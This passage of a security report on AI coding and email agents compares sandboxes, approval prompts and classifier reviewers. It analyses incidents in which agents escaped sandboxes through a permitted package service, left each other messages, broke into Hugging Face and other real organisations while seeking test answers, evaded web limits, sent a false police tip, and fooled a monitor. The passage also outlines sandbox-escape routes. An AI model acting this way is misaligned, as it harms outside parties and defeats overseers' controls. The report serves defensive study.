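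| What the user must judge | No commands | Whether a command may leave the sandbox | Which folders to mount and which connections to add |

Anthropic has since loosened the strictest design for practical reasons. The whole agent originally ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer. Anthropic considers the first change minor because the virtual machine still confines the code. It is now up to users and administrators to choose safe connectors, as with any software they install.

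Isolation can also hinder detection. The security software that many companies run on staff computers to watch for intrusions can't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect the event logs afterwards, but that isn't live monitoring.

None of the three designs would do much to secure the email assistant by itself. The assistant reaches the mailbox through a connection the user has granted, and a virtual machine can't distinguish a message to a supplier from a message to an attacker. The company would still need rules on recipients and payments. The designs have also failed at times, mostly in parts Anthropic built rather than in the standard isolation software.

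### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes, though. If 93% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of all requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it handles. To measure fatigue, someone has to slip in requests that a careful person would refuse.

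Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

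Human approval therefore had a miss rate of 86% in this test. If the invoice company's manager did no better, approval would only cut the expected monthly loss from £50,000 to about £43,200.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so both missed 110. Adding human review to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even if the two had failed independently, the rate would have fallen only to 9.5%, because a second barrier this weak adds very little.

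The testers probably had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Those who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing prompts with its classifier. But even if the true miss rate were well below 86%, human approval would still not be a strong barrier.

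Independent surveys have found similar results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

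Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that training may not fix approval fatigue, though it doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners described how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people are more likely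 to overstate their care than understate it.

Another problem besides fatigue is that many prompts omit information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

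People do push back on requests they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger. But Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action.

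Asking users to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received approval prompts, and they then approved most of the overreach.

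### Why a tighter boundary allows lighter supervision

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve anything, including an attack, even though the second safeguard looks stricter.

Sandboxing saves developers' attention because most of an agent's actions no longer need their approval. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. For example, a developer with time to read 20 requests a day properly could read only a fifth of 100 requests, but could read all 16 that remain after an 84% reduction.

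The sandbox removes the requests that matter least. A command that can write only in the workspace and can't reach the network can do only limited harm, even if nobody reads it first. Most of the remaining requests are to cross the sandbox's boundary, where a mistake can do more harm. In the formula, the sandbox lowers *S* for everything inside it, and by freeing reviewers' attention, it can also lower *m* for requests to cross the boundary.

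The 84% figure is a reduction in interruptions and doesn't directly measure harm. Turning off every prompt would eliminate interruptions, so the reduction is good only because the operating system still enforces the boundary when no one is reviewing the agent's actions.

OpenAI has published the closest comparable figures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 actions.

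The sandbox therefore settled about 93% of the decisions without any judgement about whether an action was safe. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide likewise advises customers who find that too many routine actions need review to fix the boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

Users may turn off a boundary that asks for permission too often. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. In a bow-tie diagram, irritation with prompts is a degradation factor. A looser boundary may protect a company more if people leave it on.

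Experienced users seem to supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, they approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Isolation justifies lighter supervision only for actions whose effects stay inside the environment, such as deleting temporary files. Granting permission more readily for sending email would be a mistake, because the message leaves the environment.

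### Software that approves in the user's place

Both companies now let software make most of the decisions that remain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its version sorts an agent's actions:

1. Built-in rules and the user's settings allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them afterwards through version control.
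3. A classifier, which is itself a language model, checks everything else.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also withholds the tools' outputs. The probes from the Opus 5 tests check those instead and warn the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier works in two passes. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both passes on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches of a project, and Claude tried to delete the shared copies as well.

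| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic's claim that the classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions is based on only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the examples from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. No attacker was involved, so the 83% doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. In a separate test on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

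In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Vague requests make this mistake more likely, just as they made attacks easier in the AutoDojo experiments.

False alarms are less disruptive here than they are for the invoice company. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. Anthropic can therefore use a stricter classifier than it could if every false alarm stopped the work.

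Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

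In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems. These positions are compatible because a careful expert with time to think may well do better than the classifier, but the testers' behavior shows that ordinary prompts rarely get that kind of review.

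OpenAI's reviewer does a similar job at the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues keep it separate from the main agent because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval request as an obstacle. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering, though OpenAI considered many of the extra misses too minor to block.

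OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company warns customers not to treat it as a guarantee. These systems are detecting barriers, and they are usually better than the detecting barrier they replaced. The sandbox around them still has to limit the damage when they miss something.

### What Google and Microsoft disclose

Google has described a similar mixture of barriers for the agent in its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that the browser restricts the agent to websites relevant to the user's task. The full design has one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for ingredients therefore couldn't open the user's webmail, even if a recipe page contained instructions to do so. The software that chooses the sites never receives the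 content of untrusted pages. Google's first release tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type.

Chrome also uses a separate model to veto actions that don't serve the user's goal, and this model receives only a description of each action. The agent must ask the user before it visits a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before making a purchase. Asking only at these points should tire users less than asking about every step, but Parker gives no figures on how often users approve.

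*Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) describes three levels of supervision in Microsoft's code editor, from the usual confirmation prompts to a mode in which the agent works on its own. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suggests combining automatic approval with a sandbox for commands. For companies that build their own agents, a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) describes a setting that makes a chosen tool wait for human approval regardless of the agent's instructions. An attacker can't persuade the agent to skip this approval, but the person reviewing the request still has to notice that something is wrong.

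*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own staff. Codex can reach a list of expected websites, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff can't override the central settings. OpenAI also records prompts, approvals and blocked connections, which help its security team work out why an agent did something unusual. Such records seem to be uncommon elsewhere, since only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

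Outsiders can check the companies' designs more easily than their usage figures. Anthropic has released the code of its Claude Code sandbox, so anyone can test whether it blocks what the company says it does. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because companies rarely document such products well enough for him to know how far to trust them. But nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 93%, 84% or 83% figures, because the underlying data are private. The company also chose what to measure. Its figures are good evidence that approval fatigue occurs in a widely used product, but weaker evidence that the company's replacement is as good as it reports.

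### How developers at IBM control their agents

Most companies that deploy agents don't publish anything like this, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn what they do. Lee and colleagues recruited the 35 IBM developers in their bow-tie study from different product teams. All had built agents for users and worked on the agents' risks. Their products were most often for customer support, information technology and internal corporate services.

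Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about the product and the risks that seemed relevant to it. During a remote session of about an hour, the developer ranked five of those risks and then drew a bow-tie diagram for one of them, with controls on both sides.

Lee and colleagues report how many developers discussed each kind of control. In the last column below, this report classifies each kind as a detecting or limiting barrier.

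| Control | Developers, out of 35 | Must it recognise something hostile or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, actions or response formats | 15 | No |
| Action validation, such as a second model that checks results | 14 | Yes |
| Data-flow sanitisation, such as filtering inputs and masking private data | 11 | Usually |
| Access control | 9 | No |
| Restrictions on tools, including a preference for reversible actions | 8 | No |
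| Human approval or revision | 7 | Yes |
| Narrower goals | 5 | No |
| Time limits | 3 | No |

The developers use both kinds of barrier. One developer's access control worked much like the data-flow rules in CaMeL. If a sales database held confidential data, the agent could never use that database together with Google Search. The totals for each kind can't be added up, because one developer may appear in several rows.

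Lee and colleagues collected controls for each side of the bow-tie but counted them by strategy, so the study doesn't show how developers divide their effort between the two sides. Fixed workflows, for example, may have been on the left in one diagram and on the right in another. The diagrams themselves could show whether agent developers neglect the right-hand side, as the students in Meland and colleagues' experiment did.

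Lee and colleagues' main finding is that developers often make an agent safer by making it less agentic. They identify four qualities that make a product agentic: it acts without much supervision, works in a complex environment, pursues complex goals and adapts to new situations. The developers' controls reduce all four. One team replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow, and another gave its agent easier problems. A third developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

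Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that controls require, which continues after release because new attacks keep appearing. Teams also could not apply some controls themselves. Fifteen developers described parts of the risk as belonging to someone else, such as the team that built a tool their agent used.

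Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their detectors and other controls were themselves inconsistent, often because these also ran on language models. One said that a model-based check introduces "another point of failure". Some access rules had the same weakness because teams had written them as instructions, which an agent can ignore, instead of enforcing them in ordinary software.

Nineteen developers were concerned about the model's accuracy, and ten about attacks through the tools and data that an agent uses. Inaccuracy adds to *F*, the number of harmful mistakes that happen without an attacker, so it strengthens the case for limiting the damage an agent can do.

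All of this evidence comes from one company, and from developers who had already worked on risks and were probably more aware of them than most. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although researchers from outside IBM also took part in the analysis. A count of 9 for access control means that nine people talked about it, and the other 26 products may also have had it. Nobody tested whether any of the controls worked. The interviews are better evidence of the trade-offs developers face than of how common each control is.

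### Limits that give an agent more freedom

The IBM developers found that limits made their agents less autonomous, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI found that a sandbox let theirs work longer without supervision. The results seem to differ because a fixed workflow takes decisions away from the agent, while a sandbox restricts only where the agent's decisions can have effects. With a sandbox, a person no longer needs to check each decision.

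Programming suits this second kind of limit unusually well. Most of the work takes place in one folder, version control can undo many mistakes, and the agent can do a lot before it needs anything outside that folder. A customer-support agent has to change real accounts and write to real customers almost from the start. Its developers can't confine it to harmless work as easily, which may be why so many at IBM restricted the agent's choices instead.

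Some of the same techniques may still apply. A support agent could queue refunds, and software could release the small ones together at the end of the day. Developers seem to want this sort of arrangement. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses described agents with clear bounds, visible actions or effects that users can reverse.

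## Incidents and what they show about each barrier

Experiments usually test one barrier at a time, while an incident shows how several behaved together, including any that people wrongly assumed were working. Anthropic and OpenAI published an unusual number of incident reports in 2026. In some cases an attacker had deceived the agent or its user, and in others there was no attacker.

### Four failures in Anthropic's products

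In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a phishing email as an exercise. It looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code, but one of the prompt's steps would leak the colleague's cloud credentials. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude leaked the credentials 24 times.

The cause here was a deceived user, which most barriers on the left of the bow-tie diagram don't cover. Probes and trained resistance target instructions in outside material, but this attack was in the user's own message. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have acted the same way.

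Only a limit on the agent would have worked reliably, either a block on outgoing connections or a rule that kept it out of the folder with the credentials. A filter that matches exact text might have missed encoded credentials.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the discussion had itself become a source of hostile input. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

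A second failure involved an allowlist, a list of the internet domains an agent may contact. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported that a file with planted instructions could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The software that filtered outgoing connections let the documents through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

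Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but it now thinks of each entry as a grant of capabilities, because approving a domain approves everything the agent can do there. Suppose the email assistant's company approves a file-sharing site so that the assistant can download suppliers' invoices. If the site accepts uploads to any account, the assistant can also send the company's files to strangers.

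Anthropic fixed the problem by letting through only requests that carry the session's own access token, so an attacker's credentials no longer work. The new check is still a limiting barrier, because it checks whose account a request uses without judging whether the request is hostile. It would be hard to replace with detection after the fact. Anthropic warns that when a planted instruction leads an agent to leak data this way, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

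In the third failure, a safeguard came too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings first, and those settings could contain commands. Opening an attacker's project could therefore run the attacker's code before the user answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of such flaws. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the settings.

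A more careful user would have been no safer, because the damage came before the user's decision. The attack also didn't require the model to follow a hostile instruction. A bow-tie diagram centred on adoption would leave this attack out, because the attack went from cause to consequence without passing through the top event.

The fourth problem is that security software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The machine is a barrier that limits damage, but it also weakens detection, so damage can grow until someone reads the logs. For example, if isolation halves the damage an intruder can do each day but triples the days before anyone notices, the total damage rises by half. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss monitoring with customers early.

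### OpenAI's tests and the one permitted service

The largest incident involved no outside attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested how well its models could hack. The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, but they could use an internal service to install software packages. They found flaws in that service and used it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. They then looked on other companies' systems for answers to the tests.

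In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One of the models also copied some private test data into a public dataset, which nobody can fully undo.

A bow-tie diagram for this incident needs a wider top event, such as "the agent sets out to do something its operator did not authorise". OpenAI attributes the incident partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

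OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package service, the sandbox's one deliberate opening. As with Cowork's allowlist, the permitted service could do much more than the task required.

OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so this finding doesn't show how well its monitors would have worked in July.

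Some detectors did work at the time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the package service on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The company began stopping the tests only after another alert on July 19.

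On June 27, OpenAI's barrier detected the problem but failed at the decision. A lower miss rate would not have fixed that.

Another failure closely resembles prompt injection, but without a human attacker. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated that message as authorisation. Some other agents refused to take part. One agent's output can therefore be hostile input for another.

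The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products, presumably in part because the tests ran in a separate research environment. But the agents still gained full control of a research cluster, and the separation didn't protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since changed both kinds of barrier. It is building more isolated sandboxes and network controls that should hold even if one supporting service fails. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in tests and training. Responders to the most severe alerts must also pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to people by making a pause the default, whereas the June 27 test continued unless someone decided to stop it.

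### A sandbox with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations while looking for the answer to a hacking exercise. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that had happened in January.

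A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Claude's prompts included a statement that it had no internet access. This statement was not a barrier, and it may have made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

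At first, Anthropic mostly blamed this false statement. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that it lacked authorisation. Accurate instructions would therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

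Different things bounded the damage in each incident:

- The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not the organisations that Claude attacked.
- In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it.
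- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued, so this was probably luck.
- The January run ended only when the model used up its computing budget, as SecurityWeek reports.

The computing budget worked as a limiting barrier, but it was far too large to prevent a break-in. The runs in these incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody had chosen the budget with break-ins in mind.

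Anthropic also tested which of its detectors would have caught the first three incidents:

| Detector | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught this behaviour |
| Classifiers against hacking in the public model Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifier | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

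The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Claude's reasoning that the systems were simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, but it compares perfect isolation with existing detectors, and the isolation Anthropic actually had stopped none of the four incidents.

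Irregular also supplied tests to OpenAI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access in one of Irregular's tests, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which one supplier's mistakes removed the same barrier from two companies' tests.

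In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to Axios, the models in the Institute's tests created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The Institute no longer allows internet access by default.

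### Overreach in everyday work

Hacking tests are unusual because the operator has asked the agent to break into something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less dramatic behaviour, and Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) explains how the company found it. The company's review included tests of ordinary online tasks, which need access to real websites.

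Anthropic groups its findings into four kinds of action. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests.

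In the last two kinds of action, Claude got around a limit that blocked its goal. A person might have stopped and reported that the page required payment. Developers who design limits only for attackers may therefore be surprised, because an agent doing its assigned work can also test those limits, perhaps many times a day.

Rijo reports that Claude used a form to send a police department an invented tip. Agents fill in forms routinely, and often harmlessly, but the company can't take back information that officers have already read. A rule that held forms addressed to outsiders for review would have covered this case even if no one had predicted a false police tip.

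Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring was reliable. It used a limit to give itself time to improve a detector. In the meantime, it can't run tests that need the real web. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about these cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle unfamiliar ones.

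### Whether limits cover more causes

Part of the argument for limiting damage first is that limits also cover harm that no attacker caused. The incidents allow a rough test of this claim.

| Incident | Cause | Could a scan of outside text have found an attack? | How the limits failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing exercise | A deceived user | No, the user sent it | Nothing blocked the connection or protected the credentials |
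| Cowork's allowlist | A planted file | Yes | The approved service accepted uploads to any account |
| Claude Code's settings | A planted settings file | Not by scanning what the model reads, since the commands ran first | The request for approval came too late |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Agents looking for answers | No outside attack to find | The one permitted service had flaws |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Agents looking for answers | No outside attack to find | The internet was on by mistake |
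| Anthropic's October cases | Agents working around obstacles | No outside attack described | The internet was on, often deliberately |

A classifier that scans outside text before the agent reads it could have helped in only one of the six rows. A strict enough limit on outgoing connections would have prevented most of the harm in five of them, though in the October cases it would also have blocked some of the intended work. The claim about breadth therefore holds up well when such limits are compared with detectors that look for hostile text.

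It is much weaker against detectors that examine what the agent does. The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic tested afterwards flagged most of the break-ins, although no attacker had written anything for a classifier to find. A break-in looks much the same whether the agent is following a stranger's instructions or cheating on a test. A company worried about mistakes as well as attacks should therefore check actions, with a limit, a detector or both, before it buys a second scanner for incoming text.

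Because a limit protects against many causes of damage, one mistake in setting it up can expose the company to all of them. The mistake may also go undetected for months. Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access as early as January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July.

A missing limit is often easy to find. A program inside the sandbox can try to open an outside web page, and if the page loads, the limit isn't working. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem. A simple check wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox, because its agents used previously unknown flaws. Detectors are harder to check than limits because a detector's miss rate depends on which attacks the tester chooses.

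### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

Researchers at Pillar Security have found a similar weakness in commercial coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the boundaries of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox then ran or loaded the file.

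| Type of flaw | Cases | Products |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allows everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list is incomplete. | 1 | Antigravity |
| Project settings can contain commands, which a program outside the sandbox runs. | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) |
| The product approves a command by its name without checking what the full command does. | 1 | Codex |
| The agent can ask a more powerful program on the same computer to act for it. | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |

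The last type is another confused deputy, much like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file.

The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose the email assistant has no payment tool but can save spreadsheets in a shared folder. Suppose also that the accounting software imports every spreadsheet in that folder overnight and makes the payments listed. The assistant can then make payments by saving a spreadsheet there. A company that lists only the agent's own tools would miss this, so it also has to check which programs use the files the agent writes.

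Developers fixed most of the flaws. Miner (2026) reports in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that Cursor fixed its flaws and OpenAI fixed the one involving approved commands. The developers disagreed about the shared flaw in the last row. Cursor fixed its version, OpenAI classed the report as informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. Google rated the two Antigravity flaws as hard to exploit, and Pillar lists no fix for either.

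Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff between programs, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. The developers' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, but not that attackers had used them. The fixes also don't show that most sandboxes have similar flaws, because the researchers looked for escapes and published those they found.

In Pillar's *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, Karliner (2026) calls OpenAI's incident the best example yet of this pattern and argues that sandboxing an agent is not the same as containing it. The incident does fit the pattern, since the package service was a trusted program outside the sandbox that acted on the agents' requests.

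In September 2026, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, in which he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He notes that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but also that OpenAI rebuilt the package service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. He adds that the escapes have continued. When he wrote, OpenAI had just paused training of its latest internal model after an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot.

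These facts point to two problems. Fixing known flaws promptly and stopping the tests in June are matters of running a sandbox well, and most companies could do better at both. Unknown flaws are harder to deal with, because even a well-run sandbox will have some, and capable models are getting better at finding them. A sandbox with fewer connections to other programs gives an agent fewer places to look for flaws. Unknown flaws are also a good reason to keep monitors running on agents that are supposed to be contained.

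Most companies face a weaker version of the second problem. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, turned off some safeguards and given them very large amounts of computing power. It found that in these tests, the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An assistant that reads invoices is much less likely to attack its own sandbox, although an attacker could plant text telling it to.

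### Contained attacks are seldom published

Published incidents make every barrier look less effective than it is, because an attack usually becomes public only after it has passed all the barriers in its way. If the email assistant tries to send a contract to a stranger and the mail software blocks it, people outside the company are unlikely to hear about it. Well-documented cases in which narrow permissions or backups kept a loss small are therefore hard to find, even if they happen every day.

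Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, contains a rare report of limits that held. The company searched records of recent internal tests and, among those that used its own sandbox software, found none in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach outside systems. Models had exploited some mistakes in how staff set up sandboxes, but had not compromised anything outside. This is evidence against the view that capable models can escape any sandbox, though it depends on the search having missed no escapes.

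Searches can miss incidents. The first review of Anthropic's hacking tests missed the January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, from which software selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

The people affected may not notice either. Claude had broken into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. Anthropic began its first review only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. A company that never searches its records can therefore seem safer than Anthropic or OpenAI just because it has nothing to publish.

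Rates can mislead too. The six runs in Anthropic's first report amount to about one in 23,500, while the UK Institute found unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. But the Institute had deliberately turned on internet access and counted a wider range of actions. Neither figure is a barrier's failure rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how often agents tested that barrier. No rate can be calculated from Anthropic's October report because, as Rijo notes, it gives neither the number of incidents found nor the number of records reviewed.

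Incident reports are much better for finding out how barriers fail than how often, because published accounts leave out the incidents that barriers contained. To measure frequency, a company has to use its own records. It could log every payment that the cap blocks and every message that the mail software blocks, then investigate a sample to see how many came from attacks, how many from the agent's mistakes and how many were legitimate. The attacks and mistakes are contained incidents, and the rest show how often the limits block legitimate actions.
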